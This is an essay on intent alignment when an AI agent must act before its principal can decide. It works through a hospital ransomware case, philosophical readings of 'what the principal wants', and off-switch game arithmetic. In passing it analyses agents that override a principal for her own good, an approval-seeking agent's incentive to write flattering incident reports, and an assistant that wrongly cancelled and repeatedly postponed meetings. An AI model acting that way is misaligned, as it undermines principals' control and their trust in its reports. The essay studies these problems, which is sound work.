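# Intent alignment when there is no time to ask: acting for a principal who cannot decide fast enough

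## Intent alignment and the problem of too little time

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the system, called the agent, acts. Lawyers and economists use the same two words for clients and their solicitors, or owners and their managers. Intent alignment is easiest to apply when the principal has already decided, or could decide if the agent asked. It is much harder to apply when the agent must act before the principal could even consider the question.

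An AI agent might be guarding a hospital's network at three in the morning while the administrator responsible for it is asleep at home. The agent detects what looks like ransomware (software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key) spreading from machine to machine, and it has 60 seconds to act. Cutting the network would stop the spread but would also take down the ward monitors, which use the same network to send patients' heart rhythms and oxygen levels to the nurses' station. The administrator would need about 20 minutes to wake, understand the situation and decide.

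Hospitals do face this choice, though people usually make it. In October 2026 Parkview Health disabled its network after suspicious activity, and patients lost the use of its online portal (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident blocks Parkview Health patient portal in Indiana and Ohio*). A week later, staff at the University of New Mexico's health system received an alert to switch off and unplug every desktop, and the system turned ambulances away for about two hours (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). All its facilities were working again two days after the attack (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a worse case from October 2020, in which the IT team shut down all network access at the main site at once and staff lost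 the medical records, the imaging archive, email and the phones.

Neither waiting nor disconnecting is safe in the example. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies, along with accounts that patients and staff posted on Reddit. Hospitals under attack lost patient and fetal monitoring, among many other things, and nurses handed out bells and whistles where call alarms failed. The review also cites an estimate that in-hospital mortality rose by 34% to 38% while systems were down. These harms came from attacks, so they don't show how much harm a deliberate disconnection would cause, but it would take down many of the same systems. The evidence is therefore a reason against waiting, because the ransomware may reach the monitors anyway, and also against disconnecting, which would certainly take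 them down.

### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, defined intent alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he gave this the more specific name "intent alignment".

The definition concerns motive, not competence. Christiano's example is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind it, and still be aligned. Knowing more about H would help the assistant make fewer mistakes, but it would not make the assistant more aligned.

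Christiano makes the point precise with a distinction from philosophy. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading (roughly, "as described"), A is trying to do what H wants, because A aims to do whatever H wants and buying apples is A's best guess at what that is. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing itself"), A is not, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get any. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. He grants that someone could defend the *de re* reading, but thinks it would bring in problems that call for quite different methods.

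Two agents responding to the hospital's ransomware attack could take opposite actions and both be fully intent-aligned. One cuts the network because it believes the administrator would put stopping the ransomware first, while the other leaves the network up because it believes she would never leave patients unmonitored. At most one of them is right about what she would want. The definition of intent alignment therefore cannot determine which action an agent should take, and it was never meant to.

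Separating motive from competence is reasonable when there is time to correct mistakes. If H wanted oranges and gets apples, H can say so, and the loss is one trip to the shop. When the agent has 60 seconds and no chance to correct a mistake, the quality of its guess matters about as much as its motive, but the definition treats the guess as a matter of competence. Motive and competence also become harder to tell apart. One agent might cut the network because it badly misjudges the administrator, and another because its training left it with a fixed aversion to infected machines, whatever she thinks. Their logs for that minute could be identical. Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody has settled how words like "motive" apply to a machine. He argues that a system's motive can't be inferred from the objective its developers trained it on, just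 as it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximise reproductive fitness because evolution optimised them for it.

On Christiano's account, an aligned agent decides whether to ask H by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident the agent already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. The agent can get this wrong. But the calculation assumes that if the agent asks, the answer will come in time to be useful. The hospital agent can call the administrator in the first second, and probably should, but a considered answer will still arrive 19 minutes late.

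The definition still applies when the hospital agent cannot reach its principal for a few minutes. The agent knows who she is, has worked under her for months, and can talk to her tomorrow, so it can keep trying to do what she wants in the meantime. Christiano does remark that it may be meaningless to call an assistant aligned if it cannot recognise or communicate with H, but he is referring to systems of very low ability.

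### Wishes, preferences, interests and intentions

Whether an AI is trying to do what its principal wants is a separate question from whether she wants anything definite. Christiano found the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying". In ordinary speech, it can mean at least four different things.

The administrator may wish that criminals would leave hospitals alone, but this doesn't imply anything about what she will do. A preference ranks options, as when she would rather lose a day's records than a patient. She can have a preference without ever having thought about it, if she would choose that way when given the options. An interest is what is good for her, or for the hospital she answers for, whether or not she sees it. It may be in her interest for the agent to wake her tonight even though she would much prefer to sleep.

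An intention is different because it settles something. A person can want two incompatible things for years, but someone who intends to replace the old monitors in March has stopped debating whether to and started working out how. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) built a theory on this feature, in which intentions are elements of partial plans that people use to organise what they do over time and with one another. The hospital administrator has a partial plan of sorts, to keep the wards running and keep intruders out, but it doesn't cover tonight's question. She has no intention about the ransomware, because she doesn't know it exists, though she has wishes, preferences and interests that bear on it. The rival readings of "what the principal wants" disagree about which of those should stand in for the missing decision.

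The term "intent alignment" can cause confusion about whose intent is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three kinds of intention: intending to do something later, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. The "intent" in intent alignment is most naturally read as the second kind, and it belongs to the agent. It is what the agent is trying to do. The principal need not have an intention for the agent to carry out, so an agent can be intent-aligned with someone who has decided nothing, provided there is something else about her for it to aim at.

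### Longer than the window

Two quantities describe the administrator's predicament. The decision window, W, is the time between the moment a choice arises and the moment after which acting no longer helps. The deliberation time, D, is the time the principal needs to learn of the choice, understand it and decide:

D = time to learn + time to understand + time to decide

There is too little time when the principal needs longer to decide (D) than the situation allows (W). In the hospital example, W is 60 seconds and D is 20 minutes, so the administrator needs twenty times as long as is available.

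Research on sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, suggests that twenty minutes is not slow for answering one yes-or-no question. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* (McFarlane, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual duration of sleep inertia at up to 30 minutes, with reports of as much as four hours. It also describes a 1999 experiment in which Dorothy Bruck set off smoke alarms at night in the homes of 36 children and adults. Of the people who woke, 95% did so within 32 seconds. Even a 32-second delay could use up half of the hospital's window before anyone started reading the alert.

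There is also no obvious way to speed up recovery from sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) had some of their 42 volunteers do breathing and muscle exercises on waking. Within the first 20 minutes, their reaction times were 49 milliseconds shorter than those of a control group. However, the study was small and exploratory, and the exercises themselves took five minutes.

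D can exceed W for four quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The event may move too fast for the principal to decide. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. This "breakout time" doesn't measure how fast ransomware encrypts files, and the figures come from a company that sells protection. If the figures are right, whether there is time to ask depends heavily on the attack. If the alarm went off at the moment of entry, an administrator who needs 20 minutes would beat the average intruder by nine minutes, but she might still be asleep when the fastest reached a second system. Christiano expects events in general to speed up. He told Filan that changes which now take decades may come to take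 a couple of years and then a couple of months, with much of the activity passing humans by.

A principal may have too many decisions to make in time. Suppose the agent sends the administrator 40 alerts an hour during the day, each of which takes her three minutes and can wait ten. She could easily handle any one of them in time, but together they make two hours of work in every hour. By the end of the first hour, a new alert waits another hour before she opens it, well past its ten-minute limit. More staff would help here, whereas a second sleeping administrator would not help with a 60-second deadline. In his interview, Christiano describes the same problem on a larger scale: a very rich person gives instructions to subordinates but can never find out what is happening on the ground. He uses this to illustrate AI systems that are *not* aligned. But the rich person would be no better informed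 if all the subordinates meant well and there were ten of them for every human being, the ratio Christiano imagines.

The principal may be out of reach because she is on a flight, under anaesthetic, or has a dead phone. Even a six-hour window may then be too short, because there is no upper limit on how long she could take to learn of the choice. In a cyberattack, either the attack or the defence can also cut off communication. The hospital that shut off its network in 2020 lost its phones as a result. An agent that shuts off a network and plans to consult the principal afterwards may find that it can no longer contact her.

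The principal may also answer without having had time to think. McFarlane and colleagues quote a firefighter from an earlier study who recalled waking with the pager in hand, pressing its button and going straight back to sleep. Anyone who saw only the pager's signal would have believed the firefighter was on the way.

### Why a hurried answer looks like consent

Suppose the agent in the hospital messages the administrator that ransomware is spreading and asks whether to cut the network. She taps "yes" after 15 seconds, well inside the window, but she would need 20 minutes to think the decision through. The agent now has a question, an answer and a timestamp, which is all it would have if she had taken those 20 minutes.

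When an event moves too fast for the principal, or a message never reaches her, the agent gets no answer. That silence can trigger a fallback, the arrangement for what happens if the agent asks and hears nothing within the window. A thoughtless "yes" prevents the fallback from triggering and also shifts responsibility to the principal. The next morning, an administrator who approved the agent's request may well believe that she made the decision, particularly if things went well. But consenting to an action requires some understanding of what it involves, and she may not have realized that the monitors would go dark.

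*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which junior officers, woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis, made markedly worse decisions than a daytime control group. The paper's own study found that waking people at night did not strengthen anchoring, the influence of a first suggested figure on later estimates. Grogginess therefore doesn't worsen every fault of judgment, but it does seem to impair planning and taking in information, which the officers needed and the administrator would need.

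However, an administrator who rehearsed this very case last month could give a considered "yes" in ten seconds, because she has already done the deliberating. A better test than speed is whether her answer would have changed if the facts had been different, for example if the alert had warned of six patients on ventilators or had named a single infected printer. If she would have tapped "yes" to any alert, the agent learns nothing from her answer about what she wants.

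Four arrangements let an agent act for a principal who cannot decide in time. A standing instruction, which the principal gives in advance and can revoke, tells the agent what to do under certain conditions, such as "if ransomware reaches a second ward, cut the network". A precommitment is an advance decision that the principal has deliberately made hard or impossible to reverse in the moment, as when the administrator installs a cut-off that she cannot override that night. A default rule determines what the agent does when nothing the principal has said covers the case. Delegated judgment authorizes the agent to decide by its own assessment of what the principal would want or what serves her.

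## What the principal wants when no decision has been made

All four arrangements require the agent to aim at something about its principal, and the administrator has decided nothing about tonight's ransomware. It can therefore seem that an agent cannot be aligned or misaligned with her on this question at all. With H standing for the principal, as in Christiano's definition, the argument runs:

1. An agent is aligned with H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do.
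2. H has formed no want about this choice.
3. So there is nothing here that H wants the agent to do.
4. So nothing the agent does here is aligned or misaligned.

Step 2 is true if "want" means a decision or a considered preference, but false if "want" also covers preferences she has never thought about.

Step 3 therefore doesn't follow. It would follow only if H had no wants that *bear on* the choice, but step 2 establishes only that she has none about the choice itself. If the agent spent its 60 seconds selling the ward passwords, it would be acting against her wants, even if she had never imagined it doing so. But her general wants don't determine which of the two serious options she would prefer, because she cares both about stopping the ransomware and about keeping the monitors on.

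Another problem with step 4 is that, on Christiano's *de dicto* reading, the agent aims at whatever H wants, and people can aim at things that turn out not to exist, as when someone searches a drawer for keys that are in the car. But this reply doesn't work when the agent already knows that the thing doesn't exist. An agent that knows the administrator has no view on cutting the network can't sincerely try to act on that view, just as someone who knows the proof that there is no largest prime can't sincerely try to find it. The agent has to act on something else about her, which could be an earlier plan of hers, the answer she would give if asked, the decision she would reach with full information and time, her interests, or her later approval.

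### An earlier plan that covers the case

Suppose that in March the administrator settled on a policy that nobody takes the network down until every ward has been warned. She wasn't thinking of ransomware, but the policy applies tonight.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding as each occasion arises. The first is coordination. The second is that deliberation takes time, so people who settle a matter early can act on careful thought even when they have no time to deliberate in the moment.

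A plan helps with both by posing problems and ruling out some solutions. Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. He also plans to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to choose between a cab and a bus. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes a policy as a general intention, so a policy does the same for a whole class of occasions. On this reading, the administrator tonight wants whatever completes her plan. That plan rules out cutting the network without warning, so the agent has to work out how to warn every ward in 60 seconds.

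Plans would be useless if people constantly reopened them. Bratman imagines someone who chooses the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might change their mind, but it takes time and can upset other plans that depend on this one. If these drawbacks outweigh the gain from switching, he argues, it is reasonable to carry on, even though it would have been reasonable to switch after stopping to think.

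The agent therefore needs to know not only the policy but also what the administrator was assuming when she adopted it, and which surprises would make her reopen it. A patient's advance directive raises the same difficulty. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed a way for artificial agents to deal with such surprises, given that the world may change while an agent is still deliberating. One filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, which saves the effort of weighing them. A "filter override" runs alongside it and lets a conflicting option through if certain preset conditions hold, and the agent then weighs that option against the plan. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer save much thinking, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent ignores emergencies.

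Without an override, the March policy could easily fail. Suppose the administrator adopted it believing that an attack takes half an hour to spread and that warning the wards takes five minutes. Tonight, however, the ransomware will reach the monitors long before the wards have all been warned. An agent that keeps the network up to follow the policy loses both the monitors and the records, even though the administrator would have dropped the policy as soon as she understood the alert.

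Bratman worries about a version of this problem. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship" because they would keep a promise on the grounds that promise-keeping does good in general, even when breaking this one would plainly do more. To avoid a similar worship of habits, Bratman holds that if reconsidering a plan seems obviously worthwhile to someone, she must do it, unless she has reason to distrust her own judgment. However, he conjectures that designers of AI planners can do without this exception. They can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering works best in the long run, even if it sometimes holds the machine to a plan that is obviously worse in a particular case.

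That conjecture applies better to a machine carrying out its own plans than to one carrying out someone else's. Bratman keeps the exception for reflective people like the administrator, so a policy that she would obviously abandon is poor evidence of what she wants. Reconsidering would take her 20 minutes but might take the agent a second, so the agent has little reason to stick to the plan to save time. It still has reason to do so for coordination, because nurses who expect a warning may have left patients with only a monitor to watch them.

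### Her answer now, and her answer on reflection

The agent could instead predict what the administrator would say if it woke her. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a model that does this a delegate, after political representatives who vote as their constituents would. In their experiments, language models read biographies of 100 invented American voters and predicted how each would vote on a range of policies. To predict the administrator's answer, the agent would need to know her priorities and how she thinks when she has just woken up.

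It would also have to settle how to word the imaginary question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 how much wording can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Given this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other people read the same options described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Only 22% chose the certain programme.

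The administrator might similarly say yes to "Shall I stop the attack and save the records?" and no to "Shall I switch off the heart monitors?", although both questions describe the same act. Her answer would then depend on the wording, so the agent would be choosing her answer when it chose the wording. The agent could use a fair wording that names both effects, but it would need some standard beyond what she would say to decide what is fair.

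Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, replied to Christiano's 2018 post by comparing a human to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. His broader worry was that a much more powerful system could not safely ask a person arbitrary questions and trust the answers.

Predicted answers work better as a veto. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought it would be hard to argue that an AI is intent-aligned if it can predict that its user would refuse an irreversible action and takes it anyway. If the administrator would refuse under every reasonable wording of the question, the agent has learned something definite about her.

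Wording and grogginess should matter less if the imagined administrator has all the facts and as long as she likes to think. Christiano leans towards this kind of reading. He explained in the replies that by "want" he meant some idealisation, not just what the person currently wants. He pointed out that people already idealise a little in ordinary English. They say a helper made a mistake if the helper overlooked a fact that would have completely changed someone's mind about what she wanted. A person can even be wrong about what she wants her robot to do, because the answer may depend on facts she doesn't know. Dai replied that most readers take "want" to mean what someone wants given her present understanding, and urged Christiano to mark the idealised sense with an adjective.

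Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took idealisation much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He was writing about all of humanity, but the idea also applies to one person. The agent would then need to know how the administrator's values would develop over a long period of reflection, which nobody knows about anyone.

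Idealising the principal can also give strange results. An administrator who already knew everything about the attack would have no use for a phone call about it, even though the real one wants the agent to wake her. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the fully informed person would want for her actual, less informed self, which in this case is for the agent to call.

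Railton's repair doesn't help if reflection changes the administrator's values. Suppose that after years of study she would conclude that a hospital should accept several deaths among its own patients to keep an attack from reaching a dozen other hospitals. She now finds this monstrous and would dismiss any employee who acted on it. The agent might be able to trace a series of arguments from her present values to that conclusion, but she has never followed them, and she might have reached a different conclusion if she had met them in another order. If the agent acted on that conclusion tonight, she would think it had overruled her.

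A more modest idealisation avoids most of these problems. Because of the deadline, she lacks time to think and some facts that the agent has, so the agent can leave her values alone and ask what she would decide if she were fully awake, had read the alert and could think for 20 minutes. Relatives make a similar guess when they decide for an unconscious patient. The question may not always have a definite answer, but when it does, the answer is close to the decision she would have made herself.

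### What would be good for her

Some political representatives follow their own judgment of what is best for their constituents, and political theorists call them trustees. Fulay and colleagues gave language models this role too. In one version, a model scored how well a voter would fare, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods, once for a "yes" vote and once for a "no". The researchers then combined each set of six scores with a discount factor α between 0 and 1:

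U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The option with the higher total became the vote. In an invented example, "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five, while "no" scores 60 in all six. If α is 1, so that distant years count fully, "yes" wins 380 to 360. If α is 0.1, "no" wins about 67 to 38.

On policies that divide experts, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards each model's own default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

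The same method looked better on policies where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on those policies every model's default already matched the experts, so the models may have drifted towards their defaults in both cases, and the defaults happened to be right in this one. The voters were invented, so the experiment can't show whether the trustee votes would have made anybody better off. The models are also out of date, so their percentages may not hold for current ones.

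A hospital agent could drift in the same way. If its training relied heavily on security reports, it might favour containment by default and always conclude that containment was best for the hospital. The administrator has seen a ward without monitors and might disagree, with good reason. The agent would also need to know whose interests count. Cutting the network could protect the hospital but end the administrator's career, and the patients have their own interests.

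An agent that serves the principal's interests as it sees them is intent-aligned if she wants it to do that. But if she wants it to decide as she would, an agent that overrides her for her own good is not trying to do what she wants, however sound its judgment is.

### Approval after the fact

The agent could aim for a decision that the administrator will approve of in the morning. Bratman offers some support for taking later attitudes seriously. He describes a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine but who, when offered a second, would rather have it just this once. He thinks that a present preference normally outweighs an earlier policy, and that giving the policy priority would be "policy worship". But this diner knows that she would regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Bratman argues that people who plan identify with their later selves,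 so the regret they expect can discredit a present preference.

The diner can predict her regret because she knows how the evening will go, but the hospital agent doesn't know how the night will turn out, and the administrator's opinion will probably depend on it. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students accounts of medical decisions that differed only in the result. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's thinking more highly if the patient survived than if he died. Baron and Hershey named this outcome bias. When asked, the students said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

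Suppose the agent cuts the network, every patient comes through safely, and the administrator thanks it. Now suppose it makes the same decision on the same evidence, but a patient's heart stops without anyone noticing. The administrator may well wish it had waited, even though she wanted the same things at three in the morning in both cases.

If the agent tried to allow for this by predicting her average approval across all possible outcomes, it would still lean towards harms that are harder to blame on it. A death on a ward without monitors is easy to trace to the agent, but nobody can identify the patient whom a timely shutdown saved. An agent that aimed at approval would also have a reason to write a flattering incident report.

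Under agency law, if an agent exceeds its authority, for instance by signing a contract without permission, the principal may adopt the act afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats the ratified act "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Ratification is retroactive. In the English case *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), for example, a company's managing director accepted Lambert's offer without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer, the company then ratified the acceptance, and the court held Lambert to the contract.

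Under the *Restatement*, ratification doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of the material facts, and she must ratify the whole act or none of it. If she ratifies only to avoid a loss, she can still hold the agent responsible.

These rules determine who bears the consequences of a completed act. They can't guide the agent beforehand, because the principal hasn't yet decided whether to ratify the act and is free to refuse. She may also ratify something she never wanted. Once the network is down, the administrator might approve the shutdown only because reversing it halfway would do more damage. Even wholehearted approval at eight o'clock doesn't change what the agent was trying to do five hours earlier. If it shut down the network because of a fixed aversion to infected machines, it was not acting on her wants.

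### Whether the definition is too vague to use

These readings can recommend different acts, so the definition of intent alignment may seem too loose to be useful. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, made this objection in the replies to Christiano's post. She called intent alignment "too ill-defined" and said that, to the extent it is well defined, it is too weak to deal with the urgent core of the problem. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about how people behave are wrong, it may infer entirely wrong goals and pursue them. Kosoy asked where to draw the line between a system mistaken about what its user wants and one pursuing something unrelated. She thought the answer depended on both the algorithm and how someone interprets it.

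Shah agreed that applying the concept takes interpretation and that some cases are ambiguous, but he expected most cases to be fairly clear to someone who had all the information. He thought the system in Kosoy's example, as she had described it, was not intent-aligned, though he could see the fuzziness. He added that interpreting what an algorithm is doing can still give a lot of evidence about whether it is safe.

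Shah also argued that an imperfect approach can be the better choice. Suppose someone has to say whether 21 coin flips produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip 1% of the time. Another is perfectly accurate but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. Shah would build the first. It would identify the majority correctly about 97% of the time, while trying to build the second would give the right answer 75% of the time, assuming a blind guess whenever the machine isn't ready.

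Shah's reply works well for a system whose goal plainly isn't the user's. It helps less in the hospital, where an observer could know everything about the agent and still not know what the administrator wants, because she hasn't made up her mind. Kosoy's charge of weakness also has some force there, because an agent could sincerely aim at any of the five targets and still do something the administrator hates. Selling the ward passwords is misaligned on any of these readings, but for the choice between cutting the network and leaving it up, someone has to specify which reading the agent should use. The administrator could do that in advance, even if she never foresees this attack.

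Christiano's remark that alignment may be meaningless for an assistant that can't recognise or communicate with H applies well to a smoke detector. The detector isn't trying to do what the administrator or anyone else wants, and it couldn't learn anything about her even if she spoke to it.

It seems meaningful to ask whether an agent is aligned with H when the agent can learn facts about H that change what it does, and it may learn them long before the deadline. Developers could test for this by letting a copy of the agent learn from a different administrator, one who would never leave patients unmonitored, and then giving both copies the same alert. If both cut the network, the agent's decision probably depends little on whom it is working for. An agent on its first night at the hospital, with only a name and a phone number, is closer to Christiano's limiting case. It can recognise the administrator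 and send her a message, but for the next 60 seconds it can only guess what hospital administrators in general would want.

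## Ask, act or wait: the arithmetic of a deadline

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can often ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small game to work out when asking is worthwhile. They were concerned with whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but a robot that leaves its off switch alone and waits for permission is in the same position as an agent that asks before acting. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, note that the game models any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

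### The off-switch game

The players are a human, H, and a robot, R. R is considering an action that would be worth U to H, where U may be positive or negative. H knows U but can't spell it out for R, so R has only a set of probabilities for it. R's sole aim is to do what is best for H. It moves first and has three options:

- R can act at once, which is worth U.
- R can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
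- R can announce its plan and wait. H then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

In the hospital, the action is cutting the network, and R switching itself off corresponds to leaving the network up. Suppose that cutting the network is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because the attack is real and would spread, and −8 with probability 0.4, because the alert is a false alarm and patients would lose their monitors for nothing. These numbers are invented, and they measure how much better or worse cutting is than leaving the network up. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

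E[U] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

Without help, the agent's best choice is whichever of acting and not acting looks better on average. That choice is worth max(E[U], 0), which is also 2.8.

Now suppose the agent waits for an administrator who is rational, knows U and answers in time. She lets the agent cut the network when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the hospital always gets the larger of U and 0. On average this is worth

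E[max(U, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for such a person can never be worse than acting on a best guess. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, and therefore at least max(E[U], 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

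gain = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

In the hospital these are 6 and 3.2, so the gain is 3.2, which is the harm the administrator prevents by stopping the agent when it would have been wrong. The gain is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is 99% sure that cutting the network is right.

The argument works because H's answer carries information about U. If lightning, rather than H, determined whether R switched off, waiting would only be a random mixture of acting and not acting, and R would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two. R must also be uncertain about U. If it is certain, a rational H adds nothing and an H who might make a mistake can only do harm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for an R that learns H's preferences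 from examples of H's choices. R had a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it was still uncertain about those preferences.

### Adding a deadline

H's reply in the original game is free and always arrives. The hospital administrator's would probably come too late. The game can be extended to cover this, and the version here is an illustration, not a result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Let p be the probability that a considered reply arrives within the window, and let F be the value of the fallback:

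value of asking = p × E[max(U, 0)] + (1 − p) × F

If the fallback is to leave the network up, F is 0 and asking is worth 6p. Acting at once is worth 2.8, so asking is better only if p exceeds 2.8/6, or about 0.47. If the fallback is to cut the network when the window closes, F is 2.8 and asking is worth 2.8 + 3.2p, which is never less than the value of acting at once.

| Chance of a reply in time (p) | Asking, if silence means leaving the network up | Asking, if silence means cutting it | Acting at once |
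|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

As p falls to zero, the administrator's judgment drops out of the formula, leaving only F. If the administrator is asleep, p might be 0.01, and asking makes almost no difference to what happens. Whoever set the fallback has in effect already made the decision, so the choice of default rule matters a great deal.

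The ransomware keeps encrypting files while the agent waits for an answer, so asking first does some harm even if the agent cuts the network when nobody replies. If the delay causes an average loss of c, asking first is better than acting at once only when 3.2p is greater than c. With p at 0.01, acting at once is better if c is more than 0.032. The agent could still notify the principal as it acts, without waiting for a reply.

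The threshold of 0.47 also depends heavily on how sure the agent is. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and the fallback is inaction, but the agent is 90% sure that cutting is right. Acting is then worth 8.2 and a perfect reply is worth 9, so asking is better only if p, the chance of a timely reply, is above 0.91. If the agent is only 45% sure, acting is worth 0.1, and asking is better even if p is only 0.03.

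The figure of 6p also assumes that replies are equally likely to arrive in time whether or not cutting the network is right. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested a similar assumption for language models that make decisions in simulated automated laboratories. If the model answered late, the system rejected the sample. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the late answers of a model that reasoned before answering would have been worth about five times as much as its on-time ones. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of an answer therefore predicted about twice the benefit that the model delivered.

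People may show the same pattern, although the study didn't test them. The administrator might recognise a false alarm at a glance but need time to think about a real attack. Suppose she replies in time in 80% of false alarms and 30% of real attacks. Overall, p is 0.5, so by the simple formula asking is worth 3.0, slightly more than acting. But if the network stays up when she doesn't reply, her replies help only in real attacks she answers in time, so asking is worth 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8, which is less than acting at once.

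### Waiting for a while, then acting

Long before the off-switch game, researchers were studying agents that ask, wait and then act. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that ran around the clock at a research institute. Each assistant, named Friday, handled matters such as whether its user would make it to a meeting. In an early version, Friday sometimes asked its user and waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people at the meeting didn't know what was happening. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its time ran out and it guessed badly.

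Scerri and colleagues write this plan as H(5)A: the human has control for five minutes, and then the agent decides. For a time limit T, they calculate its value as

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − C(t)] dt + [∫_T^∞ P(t) dt] × [Q_A(T) − C(T)]

P(t) is how likely the human is to reply at each moment, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and C(t) is the loss from waiting until then. The first part of the formula covers replies that arrive within the limit, and the second covers silence. If waiting loses nothing and decision quality stays constant, the formula becomes p × Q_H + (1 − p) × Q_A. In the hospital example, where Q_H is 6 and Q_A is 2.8, this is the formula for asking first and cutting the network if no reply comes in time.

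Their model also explains the cancelled meeting. Waiting five minutes and then letting the agent decide works well when the agent decides about as well as its user, but badly when the user's decisions are ten times as good. No single time limit could suit every situation, because replies took five minutes on average when users were at their workstations, an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device, and two days when it asked whether they would give a talk.

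Friday could also gain time by postponing a meeting. The hospital agent might likewise isolate the first few infected machines. Suppose this reduces the payoff by 1 but delays the ransomware by half an hour, which raises p from 0.01 to 0.8. Even if the agent leaves the network up when it gets no reply, asking is then worth 6 × 0.8 − 1 = 3.8, which is better than cutting the network at once. In Scerri and colleagues' example, gaining time was most useful when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. An extra half-hour helps little if the administrator is on a long flight. An agent can also delay too often. One Friday agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

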